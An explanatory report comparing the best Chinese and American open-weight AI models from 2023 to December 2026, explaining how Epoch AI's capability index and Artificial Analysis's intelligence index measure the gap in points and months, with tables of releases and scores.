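# The performance gap between the best Chinese and American open-weight AI models

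## Which models are compared, and how a gap is stated

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are public. In 2023 and 2024 the best-known open-weight models were the Llama models from the American company Meta. During 2025 Chinese developers, chiefly DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, moved ahead of American ones. They still lead in December 2026, by about three months according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

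Most claims about this gap rest on one of three measurements. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates a single capability score from many tests. The company Artificial Analysis runs its own set of tests and averages the results. LMArena, a website, ranks models by which of two anonymous answers its users prefer. Much of the confusion about the gap is over which models someone is comparing and in what unit, whichever measurement they use.

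### The models

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), counts a model as open-weight if its weights (parameters) are free to download, use and modify. Users can run such a model on their own machines. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is available only through its developer's service or a licensed host.

"Open source" is a stricter condition than "open-weight", though news reports often treat the two terms as the same. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) uses "open source" only for models that also come with their training data and code. Almost no models near the top of the rankings qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.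 According to Lambert, the licences for two 2026 models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open, also require hosting companies above a $20 million threshold to sign a separate agreement. Both models still count as open-weight.

Developers state a model's size in parameters, and for most large recent models they give two figures, the total and the number active for each token (a word or piece of a word). An older model such as Llama 2 uses all its parameters for every token. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* describes the newer design, called mixture of experts, in which a router selects a few of the model's many alternative blocks, or experts, for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256 experts for each token, plus one that is always on, according to jianyuh's *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025). It therefore has 671 billion total parameters but only 37 billion active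 ones. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count largely determines how much computing each token takes.

Anyone may download an open-weight model, but some are too large to be practical on a personal computer. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters, takes up more than 600 gigabytes. Williams (2025), in *The best Chinese open-weight models*, mentions a hobbyist who got a compressed version running on a personal computer at half a token per second.

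A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks depend heavily on whether the model is a reasoning model, one trained to write out long intermediate work before it answers. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 with open weights four months later. Many later models come in reasoning and non-reasoning versions, or let the user choose how much intermediate work the model writes out, so one model name can have several scores on the same benchmark.

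The main releases of the period were these.

| Model | Developer | Country | Release | Parameters in billions, total / active | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | US | July 2023 | 70 / 70 | no |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI | China | November 2023 | 34 / 34 | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | US | July 2024 | 405 / 405 | no |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | China | September 2024 | 72 / 72 | no |
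| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | China | November 2024 | 32 / 32 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | China | December 2024 | 671 / 37 | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | January 2025 | 671 / 37 | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | US | March 2025 | 27 / 27 | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | US | April 2025 | 400 / 17 | no |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | China | May 2025 | 671 / 37 | yes |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | China | July 2025 | 1,000 / 32 | no |
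| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | Alibaba | China | July 2025 | 235 / 22 | one version of two |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | China | July 2025 | 355 / 32 | optional |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | US | August 2025 | 117 / 5 | yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | China | November 2025 | 1,000 / 32 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | China | December 2025 | 671 / 37 | optional |

(Williams and some others give 685 billion for the DeepSeek models, because the download includes an extra module of 14 billion parameters.)

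Three of the Chinese models were released between 11 and 28 July 2025. At the end of that month Willison (2025), a software developer who writes a long-running AI blog, called it undeniable that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese labs. The American models are fewer and mostly smaller. Kimi K2 has more than eight times as many total parameters as gpt-oss-120b and about six times as many active ones. The American list also has no reasoning model until gpt-oss-120b, which came out nine months after QwQ-32B-Preview. A comparison of each country's best open-weight model uses the top scorer on each side regardless of these differences, so a single release can change the gap substantially.

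### Three gaps that share a headline

A headline about China catching up in AI can refer to any of three comparisons. The first, which this report covers, is between the best Chinese and the best American open-weight models. The second is between open-weight and closed models from any country. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The third is between the best Chinese and the best American models of any kind. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% on this comparison, citing Stanford's AI Index.

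Careful sources also blur these comparisons. Meinhardt and colleagues begin their brief by saying that Chinese models, "especially" the open-weight ones, seem to have caught up with or even passed their global counterparts. "Passed" fits only the open-weight comparison, because closed American models still hold a narrow lead, as the brief says a few pages later. The brief's chart of Epoch AI's scores colours open-weight models by country but leaves every closed model grey. It therefore shows that Chinese open-weight models score higher than American ones and that closed models score higher than both, but not how far China's best model of any kind is from America's.

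America can lead overall while China leads in open-weight models, and an invented example shows how. Suppose that on some test the best American model, which is closed, scores 70. The best Chinese model scores 64 and is open-weight. The best American open-weight model scores 55. America then leads by 6 points overall, and China leads by 9 points among open-weight models. In general:

*China's open-weight lead = (America's best − America's best open-weight) − (China's best − China's best open-weight) − (America's best − China's best)*

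With the invented numbers, this is 15 − 0 − 6 = 9. The first two brackets measure how much ability each country's developers hold back from release, and only the last compares what the two countries can build. If the Chinese developer had kept its 64-point model closed, and the next best Chinese open-weight model scored 58, the lead would be 3 points instead of 9, even though both countries could build the same models as before.

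### Who gives away what

In 2025, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai released the weights of their flagship models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their flagships closed. OpenAI and Google did release open-weight models, but weaker ones. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, one of its smaller models, and launched the closed GPT-5 the same week. Google offers Gemma alongside the closed and much stronger Gemini. The open-weight comparison is therefore between Chinese flagships and the models that American firms chose to release.

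Chinese firms have commercial reasons to release open weights. Williams reports that Zixuan Li, Z.ai's product director, said some companies will not try a Chinese model through the developer's own service. Downloadable weights let them test it without sending their data to China. Meinhardt and colleagues add that open releases earn researchers credibility abroad, and that the success of open models put pressure on rivals. Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, opened its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025. Limited computing capacity is another reason. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that open weights let other companies host the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite incentive, because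 the value of their planned share sales depends on frontier AI staying scarce, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

Release policy explains a large part of the gap but probably not all of it. Llama 4 Maverick was the strongest model Meta released in April 2025, and Meta had no stronger finished model that it kept closed. Nvidia, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI also released open models that year, but Williams concluded in December 2025 that no American open-weight model matched the top Chinese ones. The comparison also leaves out a strong Chinese model, since Alibaba kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, closed.

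During 2026 the contrast between the two countries weakened. Thinking Machines, the American startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, debuted in July with an open-weight model. Meta, which had turned to closed models after Llama 4, released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, with 816 billion total and 42 billion active parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the model, and the claim in its title held until 1 December. Amazon (2026) then released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, and reported that it beat every other American open-weight model on all seven coding benchmarks it ran. Meta has returned only partly to open weights, since it is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder to itself, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

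In August, Alibaba opened the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) describes as the first open model in Qwen's top "Max" tier. In November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, as a closed model. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that Alibaba plans to make smaller versions available soon. Because Qwen4-Max is closed, it counts in the overall comparison between China and America but not in the open-weight one. Moonshot continued to open its best models, releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If more Chinese developers follow Alibaba, the open-weight gap could narrow even as Chinese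 models keep improving.

### Points and months

There are two common ways to state a gap. The score gap is the difference in points on one measure at one date. The time lag is how long one group takes to reach a score the other had already reached.

If the invented scores used earlier hold on 1 June, the score gap between the open-weight leaders is 64 − 55 = 9 points. The time lag runs from the date when a Chinese open-weight model first reached 55. If that was 1 March, the American side is 92 days behind. If nobody releases a model in the following month, the score gap on 1 July is still 9 points, but the lag has grown to 122 days.

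A new release can affect the score gap and the lag differently. A new Chinese model that scored 70 in mid-June would widen the score gap to 15 points but leave the lag unchanged, because China would still have first reached 55 on the same date. If instead an American firm released an open-weight model on 1 July that scored 64, matching a Chinese model from 1 May, the score gap would be zero but the lag would be 61 days, and a headline could correctly report either figure.

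Raschka counts back from the day an open-weight model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown daily to 93 days, though the model had not got any worse and no other open-weight model had overtaken it. A lag figure therefore needs a date and a note of whether it is the lag at release, which is fixed, or the lag as of today.

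The lag also depends on which day counts as the release. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October, twelve days before the weights came out. Counted from that day, the lag would have been 52 days instead of 64. The lag is also uncertain because a laboratory may have reached a score with a private model months before it released anything.

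Raschka's three-month gap between the Chinese and American leaders is the difference between their lags behind the closed frontier. On 3 December, Ergo was 177 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, a difference of 84 days. Those 84 days separate the releases of two closed Anthropic models, one that had reached Ergo's score and one that had reached Kimi's. The direct lag is the time American open-weight developers took to reach a score that Chinese open-weight developers had already reached. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 27 days before Ergo's, so the direct lag on the day of Ergo's release was 27 days, unless an earlier Chinese open-weight model had already reached Ergo's score.

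## Epoch AI's index: a capability score estimated from many benchmarks

A single benchmark cannot track AI models for long, because it does not distinguish between models that all score near zero or all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining results from 41 benchmarks into one score, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

No model has to take all 41 tests. The index can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models took both. The technique, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

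### From benchmark results to a score

The index uses only benchmark results, which come from Epoch's own test runs, independent leaderboards and the reports that developers publish with their models. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers can leave out their worst results, but says that its own runs and the independent leaderboards report scores whether or not they are favorable.

From these results a statistical model estimates three kinds of number: a capability *C* for each AI model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

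*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. For example, WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 145, its expected score rises from 39% to 49% on WeirdML and from 25% to 48% on ARC-AGI.

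A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the whole set of results. Nobody decides by hand which benchmarks are hard. The fit doesn't use a model's country, developer, release date or training compute. To get a score, a model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90%, because results near the extremes are weak evidence of its capability.

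The formula depends only on differences between *C* and *D*, so the scale needs two fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon calculated by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

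For its tables up to June 2026, Epoch AI estimated the error ranges by resampling. It drew new sets of results at random from the original ones, repeating some and leaving out others, then refitted the model to each set and recorded how much the scores moved. It now uses a Bayesian fit, which directly gives a range of plausible values for each score, and publishes the average of that range with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability.

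The change matters for comparisons between countries because overlap between two of the older, wider ranges is weaker evidence of a tie than it looks. In the resampled tables, even GPT-5, whose score is defined as 150, has a range of 146.4 to 157.6. Part of each range therefore probably reflects movement of the whole scale, which would raise or lower Chinese and American scores together. In the Bayesian version, the two anchor models have no error, and the other models' ranges describe their positions relative to those two.

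### The lead since 2023

The table below lists each open-weight release from November 2023 on that set a new best score for its country, using the version of the index that Epoch AI published with data to May 2026. Epoch does not publish separate series for Chinese and American open-weight models, so the two series here are built from the country and access it lists for each model. The leads are calculated from Epoch's unrounded scores.

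| Release | Model | Country | ECI | Error range | Lead after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Nov 2023 | Yi-34B | China | 117.4 | 114.5–121.4 | China, 4.3 |
| 18 Apr 2024 | Llama 3 70B | US | 122.7 | 120.5–126.6 | US, 5.3 |
| 7 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | China | 124.4 | 120.7–128.7 | China, 1.8 |
| 7 Jun 2024 | Qwen2-72B | China | 125.7 | 122.4–129.9 | China, 3.1 |
| 23 Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | US | 129.1 | 126.5–133.6 | US, 3.3 |
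| 19 Sep 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | China | 129.4 | 124.9–133.2 | China, 0.4 |
| 12 Dec 2024 | Phi-4 | US | 131.2 | 128.0–135.8 | US, 1.8 |
| 26 Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | China | 133.1 | 130.2–137.9 | China, 2.0 |
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 139.9 | 137.4–145.2 | China, 8.7 |
| 5 Apr 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | US | 133.1 | 129.7–138.9 | China, 6.7 |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | China | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 | China, 9.1 |
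| 25 Jul 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | China | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 | China, 12.7 |
| 5 Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | US | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 | China, 5.0 |
| 1 Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 | China, 5.7 |
| 27 Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | China | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 | China, 7.4 |
| 20 Apr 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | China | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | China, 10.8 |

Before Yi-34B, the best American open-weight model was Llama 2 70B, at 113.1. Alibaba's Qwen-14B was within a point of it by the end of September 2023. The lead then switched between the two countries seven times in fourteen months, and China has held it since DeepSeek-V3 came out on 26 December 2024.

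Several of the early changes are too small to trust. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B are 0.4 points apart and their error ranges almost coincide, so autumn 2024 is best described as a tie. The two changes in December 2024 also rest on margins of about 2 points.

Another weakness is that the index leaves some models unscored. It does score Microsoft's Phi-4, which led for two weeks but is easy to overlook because most accounts of American open models in 2024 are about Meta. Databricks' DBRX and Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B, both from spring 2024, are among the American models that have a row in Epoch's table but no score. Either might have ended Yi-34B's lead a little before Llama 3 did. China's QwQ-32B-Preview also has no score, so the series may date the start of China's lasting lead a month late. In the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, its staff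 said they prioritize frontier models and that coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". That probably disadvantages the American side more, since its open-weight models have mostly been smaller.

Much of the large gap in early 2025 came from reasoning models. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, neither of them a reasoning model, have the same score. DeepSeek-R1, which is V3 trained to reason, scores 6.7 points higher, and that was China's lead on the day Maverick came out. Reasoning accounts for only part of the gap, since DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, still not a reasoning model, scores 137.2, which is 4 points above Maverick.

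### How far behind was gpt-oss-120b?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b cut China's lead from 12.7 points to 5.0 in a day. It is a good test of how precisely the index can be read. All the lags below are calculated from Epoch's scores and dates.

DeepSeek-R1-0528, released on 28 May 2025, was the first Chinese open-weight model to score above gpt-oss-120b. American open-weight models were therefore 69 days behind when gpt-oss-120b came out on 5 August. No higher-scoring American open-weight model came out in the rest of the year, so the lag had grown to 217 days by 31 December.

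The 69-day figure depends on a difference of less than one point. The original R1, released on 20 January, scores 139.9, while gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8. If gpt-oss-120b had scored one point lower, R1 would have been the first Chinese model above it, and the lag at release would have been 197 days.

The error range is much wider than one point and, taken at face value, allows either an American lag or an American lead. At its lower end, 135.3, the lag at release is again 197 days. At its upper end, 148.0, gpt-oss-120b beats every Chinese open-weight model in the table until Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and there is no American lag in 2025.

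The newer Bayesian scores narrow this range considerably. In a table with scores to August 2026, Epoch AI puts gpt-oss-120b at 140.7, with a range of 135.9 to 143.5. If the Chinese models are held at their central scores, the lag at release is between 11 and 197 days. The top of gpt-oss-120b's range is below Qwen3-235B-Thinking's central score of 144.8, but the two models' ranges overlap slightly because Qwen's starts at 142.7. So China was probably ahead in August 2025, but the lag in days is close to a guess. The evidence for a Chinese lead is stronger by December, when DeepSeek-V3.2's range (144.8 to 147.7) is entirely above gpt-oss-120b's.

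Scores can also move after publication, because every new result changes the whole fit. The *FAQ* calls these shifts slight, and gpt-oss-120b's score did stay between 140.5 and 140.8 in three tables from 2026, but Kimi K2's rose from 134.8 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table to 140.6 in the May 2026 one. A five-point gap involving a recently released model deserves some suspicion until more results come in.

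### The gap in 2026

In the May 2026 table, gpt-oss-120b was still the highest-scoring American open-weight model, nine months after its release. Google's Gemma 4 31B had come out on 2 April but had too few benchmark results for a score. It scores 142.4 in the newer table, which reduces China's lead after the release of Kimi K2.6 from 10.8 points to 8.6. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra came out on 4 June and scores 143.1.

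Neither model reached the score that Qwen3-235B-Thinking had set in July 2025. By 14 July 2026 the American lag was therefore 354 days, the longest in the series since China took its lasting lead. It ended the next day, when Thinking Machines released Inkling, which scores 148.7. The first model above it that Epoch lists as both Chinese and open-weight is Kimi K2.6, from 20 April, so the lag fell to 86 days overnight. (Z.ai's GLM-5.1 passed the same score on 7 April, but its access field is blank. Counting it as open-weight makes the lag 99 days.)

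Inkling cut the score gap from 8.9 points to 3.3, measured against Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 one day after Inkling, and once Kimi K3's weights were released, its score of 157.3 widened the gap again to 8.6 points. The two models' error ranges do not overlap, since Kimi K3's starts at 154.7 and Inkling's ends at 150.6. These scores predate Muse Spark Open, Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, each of which led its country's open-weight models at the end of the year or shortly before.

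### Epoch's estimates of the other two gaps

Epoch AI's headline figures compare open models with closed ones and Chinese models with American ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that since January 2023 the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months, or about 7 points. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months and 8 points.

The four-month average lag is based on a lenient rule. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resampled fits, meaning the closed model is not significantly better. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag is six months. The 69-day figure for gpt-oss-120b uses the stricter rule. Under the lenient one, gpt-oss-120b might have counted as level with Qwen3-235B-Thinking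 on the day it was released, with no lag.

Epoch AI has also estimated that China's best models of any kind trail America's by seven months on average.

### Do public benchmarks flatter open models?

The main objection to all these figures is that developers can train towards a public test. They may include its questions, or very similar ones, in the training data, or keep adjusting a model until its score rises. The score then overstates what the model can do elsewhere. Private benchmarks are harder to target because their questions are unpublished. Epoch AI accepts that the ECI may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models, because there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models train towards public tests more than developers of closed ones.

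A study posted on the forum LessWrong used 17 benchmarks to compare open and closed models. It estimated that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. If that is right, public tests understate the gap by about four months.

It is less clear that this affects comparisons between open models. If public tests inflate the scores of Chinese and American open-weight models equally, China's lead stays the same. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so by a rough calculation, four months of inflation is worth nearly 5 points. If the Chinese models' scores were inflated by that much and gpt-oss-120b's not at all, the difference would be just enough to erase China's lead over gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It would erase only about half of the 8.6-point gap between Kimi K3 and Inkling.

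OpenAI's choice of tests seems to have made its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, look stronger too. OpenAI also wanted good public scores, and the ECI's May 2026 table puts o4-mini, the closed model OpenAI chose for comparison, at 146.9, about 6 points above gpt-oss-120b.

Still, the LessWrong result cannot rule out a Chinese disadvantage. The strongest open-weight models of 2025 were Chinese, so a study of the best open models mostly covers Chinese ones and cannot easily separate the effect of being open from the effect of who developed them. A more useful test would be to give both countries' open-weight models the same unpublished questions and compare how far each country's models fall below their public scores.

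## Artificial Analysis's index: an average of tests run by one company

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, runs the same tests on every model itself, so its Intelligence Index does not depend on which results a developer chose to publish. Since October 2026, most of the index's weight has been on tests with unpublished questions or answers. The company keeps replacing the tests, which makes it harder to track a gap over time.

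### Nine tests, weighted by hand

The index is a weighted average with a maximum of 100. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has four categories worth 25% each.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private or held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | produce files for long business projects | 15% | yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | carry out workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | yes |
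| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | no |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | change the code of open-source projects | 15% | yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | complete tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | no |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | do scientific research tasks on the command line | 15% | no |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | solve research-level physics problems | 10% | yes |
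| General | AA-Omniscience | recall facts without making any up | 15% | yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | answer expert questions from many fields | 10% | no |

For two models A and B on the same version, the score gap is:

*gap = sum over all tests of weight × (A's result − B's result)*

Artificial Analysis decides how much each test counts toward its index, whereas Epoch AI leaves this to a statistical fit. Two results that Amazon published with Ergo show how much these weights matter. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 35.7 and Ergo 21.3, a difference worth 2.2 points on the index. On AutomationBench-AA, they scored 73.3 and 70.0, a difference worth less than 0.2 points.

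Some of the grading also depends on other AI models. In AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare two submissions for the same task, and the company converts their verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A 100-point Elo lead on this test adds 0.75 points to a model's index score. Using three judges reduces the chance that one model's bias decides the result, but all three are closed American models. The tests are also mainly in English, which could put Chinese models at a disadvantage.

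### Why scores from different versions cannot be subtracted

Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) lists the seven tests in the index in mid-2025: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), AIME and MATH-500 (competition mathematics), and LiveCodeBench and SciCode (programming). Version 4.0, launched in January 2026, kept only GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode. Most of its seven other tests had been added to the index that winter or the previous autumn, and several had models work as agents, taking many steps with tools to finish a task. Version 5 keeps none of the seven tests from mid-2025, although it includes HLE-Diamond, a refined selection from Humanity's Last Exam.

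The company usually drops a test once the best models score too close together on it, and the replacements tend to be harder. A model's score can therefore fall sharply without any change in the model.

| Model | Earlier score (version) | Later score (version) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 68 (2.0) | 59 (August 2025) |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 update | 53 (2.0) | 22 (4.0) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 (4.0) | 43 (4.1) |
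| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 (4.0) | 44 (4.1) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 (4.3.2) | 46 (5.0) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 (4.3.2) | 58 (5.0) |

Comparing scores from different versions of the index can give the wrong gap. On 4 June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gave that American model 47.7 points on version 4.0. Twelve days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1, on which China's Kimi K2.6 scored 43. Subtracting one score from the other puts America almost 5 points ahead, but on version 4.0, where both models have a score, China was 6 points ahead.

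No fixed correction would solve this, because a new version can also change the order of the models. Kimi K2.6 was 2 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro on version 4.0 and 1 point below it on version 4.1. On 23 October 2026, Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55, 2 points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 points below GPT-6 Astra, and the gap between the best open-weight and closed models had grown from 3 points to 12.

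Almost 4 of the 12 points in that drop could come from Terminal-Bench-Science, a public test that was also new to the index. By Amazon's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro on it by 25.5 points. The drop therefore doesn't prove that Kimi's developers had trained towards public tests, even though the private share of the index rose to 60%, from 40% in early September. The change of version also cannot show whether Chinese open-weight models lose more on private tests than American open-weight models do, because the model that fell in this example was open-weight and the one that held steady was closed.

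### The lead from November 2024 to June 2026

On Artificial Analysis's index, the best Chinese open-weight model overtook the best American one in November 2024, when Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview passed Llama 3.1 405B. In the series built from Epoch AI's scores, which has no score for QwQ, this happened a month later. The choice of tests probably helped QwQ, because it was a reasoning model and Llama was not, and four of the seven tests were mathematics or programming. The date was also worked out afterward, since version 2.0 of the index began only in February 2025, and the company estimated some of the scores in its chart from developers' own claims.

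By mid-2025 DeepSeek-R1-0528 led with a score of 68. The best American open-weight model, Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra, scored about 61 according to the company's chart, so China led by about 7 points. Nemotron Ultra was also a reasoning model, and it was roughly level with the original R1 from January, which scored 60.

The gap was much smaller among non-reasoning models, with DeepSeek-V3's March update scoring 53 and Llama 4 Maverick 51. Training the first V3 to reason, which produced R1, had raised its score from 46 to 60. Most of China's lead at that point therefore seems to have come from reasoning training.

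OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August. Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2025), said it became the best American open-weight model but did not beat R1-0528, which scored 59, or Alibaba's updated Qwen3-235B, which scored 64. China therefore still led by at least 5 points.

The order reversed within weeks. On 2 September the company moved to version 3.0, which added two agent tests, one on the command line and one in customer service. In its report on the third quarter, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked gpt-oss-120b first among open-weight models. Neither its weights nor those of the two Chinese models previously above it had changed. In its year-end report, which uses version 4.0, the company also credits gpt-oss-120b with advancing the open-weight frontier. So America briefly retook the lead in August 2025 on versions 3.0 and 4.0, but not on the version in use when gpt-oss-120b came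 out or on Epoch AI's index.

Any American lead had ended by early November, when Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67 on version 3.0 of the index. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) lists the next-best Chinese model, MiniMax-M2, at 61. Kimi was one point behind GPT-5, the best closed model in the third-quarter report.

At the end of the year, China's best open-weight model on version 4.0 of the index was Z.ai's GLM-4.7, released in December, with a score of 42. America's was still gpt-oss-120b, with 33.3, so China led by about 9 points.

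The Chinese lead then grew and shrank again on the same version of the index. At the end of April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) showed Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied for first at 54, and the ten best open-weight models were all Chinese. Google's Gemma 4 31B was the best American model at 39.2, almost 15 points behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra cut the gap to 6 points in June. China also led on Epoch AI's index that month, but the release hardly changed the gap there because Nemotron 3 Ultra scored less than a point above Gemma 4 31B.

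### Do Chinese models lead because they are larger?

Comparing each country's best open-weight model ignores size. In August 2025 gpt-oss-120b had half as many total parameters as Qwen3-235B and less than a quarter as many active ones. R1-0528 was larger still. Artificial Analysis called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent model that could run on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. For a user with one such chip, the best open-weight model was therefore American, even on the version of the index that China led.

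Size cannot explain why Chinese models first overtook American ones, though, since QwQ-32B-Preview had 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 405B had almost thirteen times as many. It also doesn't explain why R1-0528 scored 8 points higher than R1, because the two models are the same size and the improvement came from further training.

A fairer comparison uses models of similar size. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page groups open-weight models by size, and its "small" class covers 4 to 40 billion parameters. Chinese models led this class in mid-2025. Among non-reasoning models, Z.ai's GLM-4-32B scored 46, at least 5 points more than Google's Gemma 3 27B. Among reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B scored about 59, while no American model in the chart with fewer than 50 billion parameters scored above 52.

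China's lead among small models had narrowed by spring 2026 but remained. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored about 42 on version 4.0, about 3 points more than the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B. Gemma beat gpt-oss-120b by 6 points with about a quarter as many total parameters, so newer models soon overcome a size advantage.

Size matters more at the top in late 2026 than it did a year earlier. 송 (2026) reported for the South Korean news site Wikitree that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is about two and a half times as many as Ergo has. Some of its lead may come directly from its size. Artificial Analysis found in its year-end report that larger open-weight models reliably recalled more facts on AA-Omniscience, while their tendency to make up answers depended less on size. Factual recall makes up 10% of version 5 of the index.

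China's lead at the top in December seems to have depended heavily on one very large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, without which China might not lead at all. When version 5 launched, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was one of the two best open-weight models whose weights were already public. In Amazon's comparison, Ergo beats GLM-5.3 on DeepSWE, a coding test (74.2 to 69.5), on AutomationBench-AA (70.0 to 62.2) and on Terminal-Bench-Science (21.3 to 5.7). This is weak evidence, since it comes from only three tests in a developer's own announcement.

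### December 2026 on the Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched a second score, the Progress Index, with version 5 to deal with the changing tests. The company defines it as an item response theory estimate, the same kind of calculation as Epoch AI's index, but based on its own evaluations. The Progress Index puts old and new models on one scale, so its scores can be compared across years.

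On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 on this scale and Ergo at 323, a Chinese lead of 14 points. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model available to the public, was at 368, 31 points above Kimi.

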